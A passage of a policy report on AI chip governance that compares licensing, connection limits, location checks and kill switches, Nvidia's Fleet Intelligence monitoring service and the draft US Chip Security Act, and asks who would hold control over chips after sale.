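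In RAND's fixed set, the manufacturer decides at the start which chips may communicate at high speed. According to Ansari, the Commerce Department's request for ideas included a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second on data leaving the group. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip checks another's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it. A regulator or other trusted party could later raise or lower the cap with a signed message.

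Whoever can adjust a cap therefore keeps power over the owner after the sale. Nobody can tighten a truly fixed set after the sale, but it is less practical because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the owner has to be able to replace them. If the manufacturer can authorise replacements, the set is no longer quite fixed, and someone again holds a key that gives them power over the owner.

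Both versions of the connection limit are easier to defeat than a licence. An owner has to unlock every chip to escape licensing, but may be able to escape a connection limit by tampering with a few chips and using them as a bridge between groups. Each group trains on its own share of the data, and the bridge carries only the averaged corrections to the model. Data could also travel through the ordinary processors in each machine, though more slowly.

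Better training methods may make the bridge unnecessary. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training ran over connections with a hundredth of the usual capacity, and the INTELLECT-1 project, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has published a figure for the connection speed that would block frontier training while leaving ordinary scientific computing alone. These training methods affect licensing less, because a chip without a licence does not run, wherever it is.

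### How close each mechanism is to use

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some have different ratings for simple and hardened versions. The table gives a selection.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working products or prototypes exist | Cloud companies refusing customers; export controls; inspections |
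| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software; chip registries; limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Metering on the chip; licences enforced by hardware; embedded off-switches; remote disablement |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Connection limits inside the chip; several parties jointly approving a training run |

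The measures in the top row apply to sales, cloud accounts and buildings, so none of them stops a chip that someone already has. The mechanisms that would act on a chip after its sale are mostly in the bottom two rows. Remote disablement has a second rating, "speculative", for its politics.

These ratings are slightly less optimistic than Petrie's 2024 timetable. Ansari considers a signed-licence system built on existing commercial security features near-term, but says one that can resist a state with physical access still requires research. The prototypes from El-Hadedy and Forzani narrow the gap a little, but neither is a hardened block in a full-size AI chip.

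CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds another four years, also CNAS's figure, for the new chips to become widespread. On those figures, if work began at the end of 2026, the chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already sold would keep running without the mechanism until they wore out or became too slow to be useful.

### The missing authoriser

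Neither of Petrie's papers settles who should hold the licensing key. The 2024 paper doesn't specify the regulator, saying only that it should probably not be the chip manufacturer, which might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver the licences, since they already have the servers. The 2025 paper treats the decision as out of scope, but a footnote lists domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers. The paper also mentions requiring several parties to sign together.

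That limit is reasonable for an engineering paper, but it leaves out who authorises the chips, which matters most to the people who would depend on them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, identifies the governing authority as whoever has the licence signing key, and treats custody of that key as a basic assumption. Petrie's circuits would work the same way for any authoriser. A chip licensed by the US Commerce Department and one licensed by a treaty organisation could be identical except for the few hundred bits that store the public key.

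## What counts as a kill switch, and what it means to control one

People who argue about chip controls disagree on what a kill switch is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. Castro attacks the same mechanism in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, because Nvidia or the US government could refuse to renew a licence and leave a foreign buyer with useless chips. Nvidia's description is narrower, covering built-in controls that can disable a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". Under that wording, a licensing scheme set out in the sales contract might not count as a kill switch.

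A kill switch, or off-switch, is any mechanism by which someone other than the owner can stop a working chip, or slow it until it is useless, without needing the owner's agreement at that moment. Agreement at that moment is a better test than agreement at the time of sale, because a buyer who accepts licensing in 2027 can still lose the chips in 2030 against their will.

### Four powers

There are four ways to stop someone else's equipment: sending a command, withholding a renewal, pushing firmware that disables it, and refusing to service it. One company often holds several of these powers, which makes them easy to confuse.

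The best-known example of a command comes from Ukraine in 2022. Russian troops in occupied Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership of 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million and took some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, quotes a local contact who said the thieves could not start the harvesters because of a remote lock. The account rests mainly on that unnamed contact, but it has some support. According to DW, the dealer, Agrotek, posted about the thefts on Facebook, and Väderstad, the Swedish manufacturer of some of the stolen machines, commented that a remote lock had stopped them from working. CNN's contact also said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock.

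Withholding a renewal requires no command. In late 2024, some solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind a house uses, stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message. The manufacturer, Deye, told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not touched them remotely. Deye said that each inverter regularly checks its own authorisation, and that sellers had no right to sell these models there because the models lacked American safety certification. Deye is the only source for this explanation. If it is right, the company made its decision when it wrote the rule, and nobody had to act later for the inverters to stop working.

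Nvidia already uses renewals in ordinary software. NVIDIA's *Licensing* page covers virtual GPUs, which let several simulated computers share one physical chip. A simulated computer that starts without a licence runs normally for 20 minutes and then drops to an idle level. One that loses contact with the licence server has seven days by default to reconnect. Kholodnova's *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia* reports that in July 2022 Nvidia stopped selling and extending licences for its cloud gaming software to Russian companies. Andreikovets's *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, citing the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, reports that a server with two Nvidia cards that used to support eight players at once could now support two. The cards still worked, but their owners lost much of the use of hardware they had already paid for.

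A manufacturer could also use firmware as a kill switch by signing an update that stops a chip from computing. Secure boot would accept the update because the signature is genuine.

The fourth power, refusing service, became a public issue in March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and European news reports suggested that the United States could switch off its allies' F-35 fighter jets. The Pentagon replied that there was no kill switch. In Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS agreed, but said the jets would soon be in trouble without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks. *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reaches the same conclusion.

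Refusing service is not a kill switch under the definition above, because the equipment works until something breaks or goes out of date. The distinction matters more for AI chips, which need few repairs. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one fleet, an owner of 10,000 chips who could get no replacements would still have nearly 9,800 working after five years. The distinction matters less for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which quickly stop working without the company's spare parts, according to unnamed people in a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by the Bangkok Post. According to the same report, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could also disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML declined to comment.

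### The roles that make up control

Controlling a chip here means being able to decide how someone else's chip can run, such as whether it runs at all, how fast, where, or with which other chips. This ability counts as control even if the holder never uses it. Usually no single person or office has all of it. The table divides it into six roles and shows who would fill each one under Petrie's 2024 plan for licensing chips through firmware.

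| Role | What the holder can decide | Holder in Petrie's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the mechanism | Whether anyone can stop the chip, and whose keys it accepts | Manufacturer |
| Signing firmware | Whether the licence check stays in place | Manufacturer |
| Issuing licences | Whether a particular chip goes on running | Regulator |
| Receiving reports | Which owners come under suspicion | Regulator |
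| Setting the rules | Who qualifies for a licence | Left open |
| Giving legal orders | What the holders of the other roles must do | Any government with authority over them |

Petrie would also let the manufacturer's servers deliver the licences, to save the regulator work. The manufacturer could not forge the regulator's signature. But a chip stops if no licence arrives, so the manufacturer could stop it by holding up delivery, just as the regulator could by refusing a licence. The owner therefore needs a way to get licences without the manufacturer, such as by email from the regulator.

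Legal orders are the hardest of the six to assess because they can apply to any of the other five. Castro fears that an American chipmaker could act on its government's behalf, in which case the company's own intentions would not protect a foreign customer. A government can also act through another government. According to the Bloomberg report, the Dutch government stopped exports of some ASML machines to China at the request of the United States. But a government's power to restrict new sales does not prove that it can make a company disable equipment it has already sold. Apple's dispute with the FBI left a similar question open.

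### The latent power of a firmware signing key

A test of electric buses in Norway is the closest parallel to the position of a chipmaker that can sign firmware. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, examined two buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports that VDL, which made the Dutch bus, could not update its software over the air, but Yutong, which made the Chinese bus, could. Yutong also had access to the battery and power management system through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. Fortune (2025) put this more strongly than Ruter did, reporting that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off.

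According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that it updates a bus only with the operator's explicit approval, and that updates affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics but not the control of the vehicle. Yutong could change its policy on what updates contain. The need for approval limits its power only if the operator can enforce it. Ruter is therefore building locally controlled firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that it can inspect an update before it reaches a bus.

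An AI chip works in much the same way. The manufacturer can sign disabling firmware with its signing key and deliver it through the ordinary update service, but the firmware also has to be installed, and the owner can usually decline. The key is therefore a latent kill switch, which becomes a working one when the owner can no longer refuse the update.

Several proposals would weaken the owner's ability to refuse updates. Petrie's plan would put legal and commercial pressure on owners to install the licensing firmware, perhaps by tying the warranty to it. The security module that CNAS proposed would force users to install a patch when someone finds a flaw. This is sensible security practice, because unpatched chips are easier to attack, but it would also stop owners from refusing a harmful update. Once a harmful update is installed, the owner cannot go back to the earlier firmware, because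 the counter blocks older versions. Only the holder of the signing key can then supply a replacement.

A company can truthfully say that it has built no kill switch while holding a key it could use to create one. In practice, the owner's protection is the right to refuse an update and a way to find out what the update does.

### Reports, locks and shared licences

If a chip's location report leads the manufacturer to cancel a customer's support, that is a refusal of service rather than a kill switch, because the chip keeps working. The report becomes part of a kill switch if whoever receives it can also withhold licences or force an update, since they can then shut the chip down because of its location.

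The CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that this bill on location checks forbids kill switches. The text that Huizenga (2026) offered in Congress in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, does less. It says the measure should not be interpreted as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". So the measure would not stop a manufacturer from building a kill switch, though it does not require one. It would also let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip it covers, which does not fit the CAIS Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem. The Secretary could set the rules and hold the reports, but the amendment by itself would give the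 department no means of stopping a chip.

A lock that only the owner can operate is theft protection, not a kill switch. NVIDIA makes the same distinction when it contrasts a phone's remote wipe, which the user controls, with a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The lock on the Melitopol machines could be either. The machines were the dealership's stock, so if the dealer locked them, it was protecting its own property. If John Deere did it, the company used a power that it might also have over a farmer who had paid in full. The Drive noted that the reports did not identify who was responsible. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, credited the dealer, but its source was the same CNN story, which does not attribute the lock to the dealer. Few people would object to the lock in this case, whoever operated it, but approving of one use of the power does not settle whether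 the manufacturer should have it.

For the same reason, a cloud company is not using a kill switch when it cuts off a customer, since the chip it turns off is its own. The customer may suffer just as much, but the remedy is in the rental contract, not the chip's design.

Shared licences are less obvious. Suppose that five states can each issue licences, and a chip accepts a licence from any of them. No state can stop the chip by refusing, because the owner can ask another. All five would have to refuse, so each state has a key but none has a kill switch. If the chip instead demanded all five signatures, every state would have one. (Petrie mentions a rule between these extremes, in which a fraction such as two-thirds of the regulators must sign.)

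Even when one signature is enough to keep a chip running, a single state can regain the power to stop it. If the other four would never license a particular owner, because of sanctions for example, the fifth alone decides whether that owner's chips run. A state with legal authority over the manufacturer might also order it to sign firmware that removes the other four states' keys. The arrangement protects owners but weakens enforcement, because a chip that four governments want to stop will keep running as long as the fifth will sign.

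### What needs new hardware

Refusing service needs no special technology, and disabling a chip through firmware needs only the secure boot and update service that many chips already have. Software can also enforce a license that the issuer can refuse to renew, as Nvidia's does for virtual GPUs and Petrie's 2024 design would on AI chips themselves. An update could also add a command to stop the chip. New hardware would do little to make such commands more effective, because the chip's owner can block them.

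New circuits are useful mainly against smugglers, who can ignore updates and warranties. Lawful customers install security patches, stay connected and want to keep buying chips. Control through ordinary software therefore works best on customers who obey the rules, and it could be used on them years before smugglers have hardened chips.

Hardware can also limit the manufacturer's power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design in which the authoriser's key is fixed in the circuit. The manufacturer could still disable the chip with bad firmware but could not take over the licensing. The owner would depend on both the manufacturer and the authoriser, but neither could do the other's job.

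## What Nvidia and the US government control today

No AI chip on sale is known to need a usage licence, so nobody yet fills the role of authoriser in Petrie's designs. But Nvidia and the US government already hold most of the other roles, and both expanded their control in November 2026. Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to report where their chips are, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on exports to countries where Chinese companies rent chips. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make the department require some form of location check on nearly all exported AI chips.

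### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each machine, and the agent streams measurements to a portal on Nvidia's cloud platform. NVIDIA (2026) has published the agent's source code with a list of what it monitors:

- **The GPU:** power, temperature, clock speed, memory, error codes and how busy the chip is.
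- **The machine around it:** the ordinary processor, memory, disk and network.
- **The supporting systems:** Nvidia's drivers and programming software, and the fast InfiniBand links between machines.

The dashboard also shows which driver and operating system each machine runs and whether its GPU passes an integrity check, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The check, a form of remote attestation, uses cryptography to confirm that the GPU is genuine and unaltered.

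Most of this is routine maintenance information that helps an operator find a GPU that is about to fail or a machine with the wrong settings. But the same figures show how hard a customer's chips are working from hour to hour, and Nvidia could probably use them to recognise a long training run spread over many machines. Nothing on the list would reveal the customer's model or data.

Nvidia has described the location feature only in general terms. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reported that the feature relies on network measurements and the customer's system configuration, not on GPS or a tracking part inside the GPU. The network measurements could be good evidence if they include timed replies that limit how far away a machine could be. The configuration is much weaker evidence. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones",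 which Nvidia describes as groups in the same physical or cloud location, but a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone, so a smuggler could assign a machine in Shanghai to a zone called Singapore.

Because the agent's code is public, customers can check what data it sends to Nvidia, but not what Nvidia does with that data.

When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that if Nvidia found some of its GPUs in China through the portal, it could not switch them off, though the data might help it work out how they got there. That is believable for a customer-installed program that only takes readings, but Nvidia's denial does not cover the latent kill switch it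 has in its firmware signing key.

### From an option to a condition of business

The service was optional at first. It became generally available in May 2026, for free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. Nvidia's stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company said the service already covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

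That number is small compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and whoever runs those chips has no reason to install the agent. The requirement is more useful against a company that buys chips openly and then diverts some of them. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 GPUs and only 7,000 appear on the dashboard, an auditor knows to ask about the other 3,000, and an inspector knows which data centre to visit. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites itself.

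One gap is that a shell company could avoid being classed as a neocloud by saying it wanted the chips for its own use. Another is that Nvidia excluded American neoclouds, although an American buyer can divert chips too.

No law requires the tool. Nvidia set the condition itself and can enforce it by refusing a customer's next order, which is a strong threat when customers have few good alternatives. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports a typical reaction from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

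The requirement also changes who the data is for. In 2025 Nvidia offered the dashboard to help customers run their data centres. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records now feed BIS audits. Nvidia's wording leaves customers to produce the evidence, but an American company runs the portal that holds the data, so the US government might not need to ask the customer.

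### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act would turn this sort of arrangement into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among those behind the House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster had earlier wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper licence. The later text omits the second requirement, which would have been a fail-closed off-switch.

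The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military. In June, Huizenga offered a new version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Under the June text, the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every data-centre AI chip that the export rules cover, whenever someone exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. The Secretary could choose from:

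- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed messages to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary thinks can show with significant confidence that the chip is not in a forbidden place.

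A chip might therefore satisfy the law without reporting anything itself. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" inspections in the first option need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can put the right machines on display, similar to what the smuggler in Malaysia did.

The Secretary's discretion also grew between March and June. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires one only to the extent consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress. In effect, the Secretary could choose how much to require, from little to continuous location checks.

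Several other provisions bear directly on who would control what:

- **Different rules for different buyers.** The Secretary may vary the mechanism "by geographical region and by party", for reasons that include foreign policy. Malaysian data centres could face constant timing checks while Japanese ones sent in a yearly inventory.
- **The list of forbidden places.** It begins with countries under an American arms embargo, and the Secretary may add any other country.
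- **Reports of failure.** The final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs.
- **The record of chips and users.** To keep its record of where exported chips are and who is using them, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in their design, manufacture, sale or physical security.
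- **Waivers.** After consulting three other departments, the Secretary could waive requirements that hurt American competitiveness and national security, if other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

None of these requirements is aimed at chips inside the United States. If an American company and a Malaysian company bought identical GPUs, only the Malaysian company's chips would go into the government's record.

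The record of every exported chip is probably the largest change. Nvidia already knows a good deal about its customers, but BIS has to combine information from licence applications, audits and tips. The record would give one government an ongoing view of much of the world's AI computing, including chips whose owners are not suspected of any wrongdoing.

### Does the Act forbid a kill switch?

The June text does not support the CAIS Action Fund's claim that the Act forbids kill switches. The relevant clause begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to".

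The word "direct" in the clause means a court should not read the section as ordering the Secretary to require kill switches or geofencing (a region lock). The Secretary would still need legal authority to require either one, but the clause would not take that authority away. A ban would read "The Secretary may not require". Even changing "direct" to "authorize" would make the clause much stronger, because the Secretary could then no longer use the Act itself as the source of that authority.

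The section's main requirement is unlikely to provide authority for a kill switch, because it concerns mechanisms that verify where a chip has gone, and a kill switch does not do that.

The provisions on later "enhancements" are broader. Two years after enactment, and then each year for three more years, the Secretary must assess possible improvements, including any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. A usage licence would prevent unauthorised use. Within two years of completing an assessment, the Secretary may require the mechanisms that seem appropriate. If the Act became law in December 2026, this power could last until about the end of 2033, and on CNAS's estimate the hardware for secure licensing could be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

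An opponent could reply that the section as a whole concerns detecting smuggling, and that Congress would probably not have singled out kill switches if it meant to allow them. A court might well agree. But another clause preserves all of the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law, so a court that found no authority in this section would still have to consider whether other export law provides it. The June text makes a federal requirement for kill switches unlikely in the near term, but a later Secretary could still argue for one.

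The exemption for chips in the United States uses the same "direct" wording but is more secure, because the main requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad.

### Whether Nvidia can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

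Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only source for the conversation, but the account is easy to believe. Nvidia was already offering a tool that could indicate which country a chip was in, and timing a signed reply needs no new science. Foster, who has worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips, is also well placed to judge the answer.

The two statements may be compatible. Nvidia could add a location check to its own chips quite easily, while a smaller member of the association might struggle. A check that works for cooperative customers could also fail against a smuggler who extracts a chip's key. When Reuters asked Nvidia whether its location technology could prevent smuggling, the company would not say.

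### Where the bill stands

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). That month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate was set to add three chip bills to its own version: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Chinese embassy objected. Negotiators were still working on the text in mid-November, and Rehman expected a final version in December.

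The latest news, from 3 December 2026, is that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Committee members wanted the measures in the year-end defence package. As of that date, the Act was not law, and it was unclear whether the final defence bill would include it or keep the June wording on kill switches, where changing one verb could matter more than most of the rest of the text.

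### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

Location checks do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. In November 2026 BIS issued rules to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion.

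BIS can refuse to license the export of chips to a data centre whose customers it distrusts, and it may be able to attach conditions to the export licences it grants. Once the chips have arrived, it cannot stop them by withholding a signature, as the issuer of a usage licence could. If a condition is broken, BIS can impose penalties or refuse later shipments, but the chips keep running in the meantime.

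The list of five countries includes Indonesia, where INF Tech rented its chips, but not Japan, where Tencent made its deal. Nvidia, however, says it is implementing the new rules worldwide. If that means applying the restrictions outside the five listed countries, Nvidia's policy will cover more countries than the government's. Nvidia also supports legislation that would explicitly authorize the rules, which suggests that their current legal basis could be open to challenge.

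Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Rudometkin told Martin that Malaysian buyers who had already passed background checks had to go through a new layer of compliance, and worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

Nvidia made its November announcements under heavy pressure. The US government is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed and an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

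The case matters here because Nvidia chooses its customers, runs the portal that receives the location data, inspects customers' sites and earns money from every sale. Whatever happened with Megaspeed, this combination of roles gives Nvidia a reason not to look too closely at a large buyer. Nvidia has set up a board committee to oversee export compliance and is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. The committee and the officer are still inside the company.

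BIS could do the checking itself, but Transformer describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. For now BIS depends heavily on tools and records from Nvidia, even as Congress questions whether Nvidia is a reliable partner.

### Who holds each role

The table applies the six roles to Nvidia's AI chips as of early December 2026. The last column covers the case in which Congress passes the Chip Security Act with the June wording.

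| Role | Holder today | Change under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the mechanism | Nvidia | Commerce decides which kinds are acceptable for exports |
| Signing firmware | Nvidia | None |
| Issuing usage licences | Nobody | None at first; possible later through "enhancements" |
| Receiving reports | Customers and Nvidia; BIS through audits | Commerce may keep its own record of exported chips and users |
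| Setting the rules | BIS for exports; Nvidia for its terms of sale | Commerce also sets rules for checking chips after export |
| Giving legal orders | The US government over Nvidia; other governments over data centres on their territory | Commerce may demand more information from companies |

The US government has a great deal of power over who gets new chips but very little over chips already in use. To disable a chip in use, it would have to persuade or compel Nvidia to sign disabling firmware, and the chip's owner would then have to install it. It was unclear whether American courts would allow this kind of order when the FBI asked Apple for help in 2016, and it still is.

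Nvidia is closer to having that power because it already holds the signing key. It lacks a way to make owners accept an update, but Fleet Intelligence could help with that. Its agent reports each machine's driver version and integrity check, so Nvidia may be able to see which neoclouds are running old software. Nvidia has already made the agent a condition of doing business with neoclouds, and it could also require them to keep their firmware up to date. It would have a legitimate security reason to do this, but the neoclouds would lose their main protection against a harmful update.

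## Whether control by one government or company is dangerous

The argument against letting one government or company hold the keys has four premises:

1. A mechanism that can enforce rules can also coerce people who have broken none.
2. Whoever controls it will sometimes be tempted, or ordered, to use it that way.
3. Buyers foresee this and turn to other chips.
4. Control by one party therefore concentrates power and also weakens the enforcement that justified it.

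Control by one government or company is dangerous if that government or company can use it to coerce people and sometimes will, regardless of how buyers react. The further claim that such control defeats its own purpose depends on buyers switching to other chips, and the evidence that they would is mixed.

### One power with two uses

Castro, writing in 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, imagined Nvidia or the US government refusing licences to an Indian company that had passed 10,000 GPUs on to a Chinese firm. The US government could just as effectively refuse licences to an Indian company that had kept every rule, in order to win a tariff concession from India, because the chip can check only whether a valid licence has arrived. Longer licences would give the company more time to object, but would give a smuggler the same extra time.

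The claim that control by one government or company is dangerous is less convincing for a mechanism that only reports. A location check cannot stop a chip from working, and Nvidia has restricted customers without one. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, reported in July that Nvidia had cut its list of authorized customers in Asia after pressure from Washington, and had sent inspectors and phoned buyers to check that their businesses were genuine. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Nvidia later told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

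In both cases, Nvidia's power came from being able to refuse the next sale. With location reports, Nvidia and BIS would know more about whom to refuse, which could help or hurt honest buyers. BIS has put five countries under tighter rules, and with reliable reports it could perhaps restrict fewer of their data centres. Reporting by itself therefore adds little power to restrict, but it makes an existing power more precise. The effect on lawful owners depends on what the recipient of the reports wants to do with them.

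### What restrains the holder

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. Many Europeans saw this as proof that Washington had a kill switch and would use it. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks they overreacted. Reiners argues that officials were responding hastily to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) with the only tool they had, export controls, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without damaging its most profitable companies.

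Reiners is probably right about the motive, but the premise does not require a plan to coerce anyone. Officials used the tool they had, and foreign customers who had done nothing wrong lost access. If AI chips had needed licences, officials would have had another similar tool.

In an earlier case, Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Fortune (2026) reported. The government needed only legal authority over Microsoft, not control of its servers, and it has the same authority over Nvidia.

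The holder does face real restraints. The Anthropic shutoff was brief. Courts can overturn an unlawful order, and a company that disabled a paying customer's chips would frighten its other customers. But the fear of losing sales restrains a company more than it restrains a government giving that company orders. That fear also discourages legitimate enforcement. At the December 2026 Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of putting profits ahead of national security for years and asked why the government had let him, according to Hendrix's transcript. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a holder that earns money from chip owners may be too slow to refuse a suspicious customer.

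A government could also promise not to use its power. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington in the summer of 2026 to join Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies. Reiners reports that Viola asked mainly for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, and didn't get even an informal one. The EU did get an informal assurance that it would not have to copy American export controls. A promise of access would have been hard to enforce, but Washington would have given up little by making it if it never expected to break it.

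### Use against companies and critics at home

The order to Anthropic affected foreign customers, but it also bound an American company. A government with power over chips also has power over its own country's AI industry, because private companies do most of the research. Bernabei and colleagues note that industry led 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning breakthroughs of 2022. They ask who would check how companies use their chips, how those people would protect what they learned, and whether an agency such as the FBI should be able to log chip use and location in a national database. An official with that database and the power to refuse licences could punish a developer that had criticised the government, or slow it down while a favoured competitor caught up.

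A government already has many ways to control how companies in its own country use AI chips. It can demand records, seize machines or take a company to court. Castro mentions that in 2024 California lawmakers proposed that data centres should be able to shut down customers who might be training dangerous models. These methods leave evidence and usually need the cooperation of a judge, the police or a cloud company. A fail-closed chip stops working when its licensed allowance runs out, so an official can disable it by not renewing the licence. The company then has to persuade a court to restore the licence before the allowance is used up. In Petrie's 2024 example, the allowance would last just under six days of continuous use.

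The largest American AI companies have seemed fairly relaxed about government oversight. Bernabei and colleagues point out that several signed voluntary safety commitments under President Biden, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an American-led international agency to verify how companies use computing power. They infer from this that firmware rules may meet less resistance than privacy advocates expect. Even if that is so, the largest companies' consent does not protect a small competitor or a university laboratory from an official who dislikes it.

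### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It demanded that the company explain the chip's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator gave two main grounds, quoted by TRT World (2025): American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Neither ground described a flaw in the H20.

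When China summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chips, the Chip Security Act was only a bill, and its location checks could not have stopped a chip from working. The proposal still gave Beijing a reason to suspect existing chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia denied the same evening that its chips had back doors or let anyone access or control them remotely.

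NVIDIA followed in August with a broader argument against kill switches. It warned that hackers could exploit a switch built into its GPUs, which are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It cited the 1993 Clipper chip, in which researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system, and which people trusted less because they knew it had a back door. The company also argued that governments and industry rushed to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws from ordinary processors, so it would be strange to build a similar danger into new chips on purpose.

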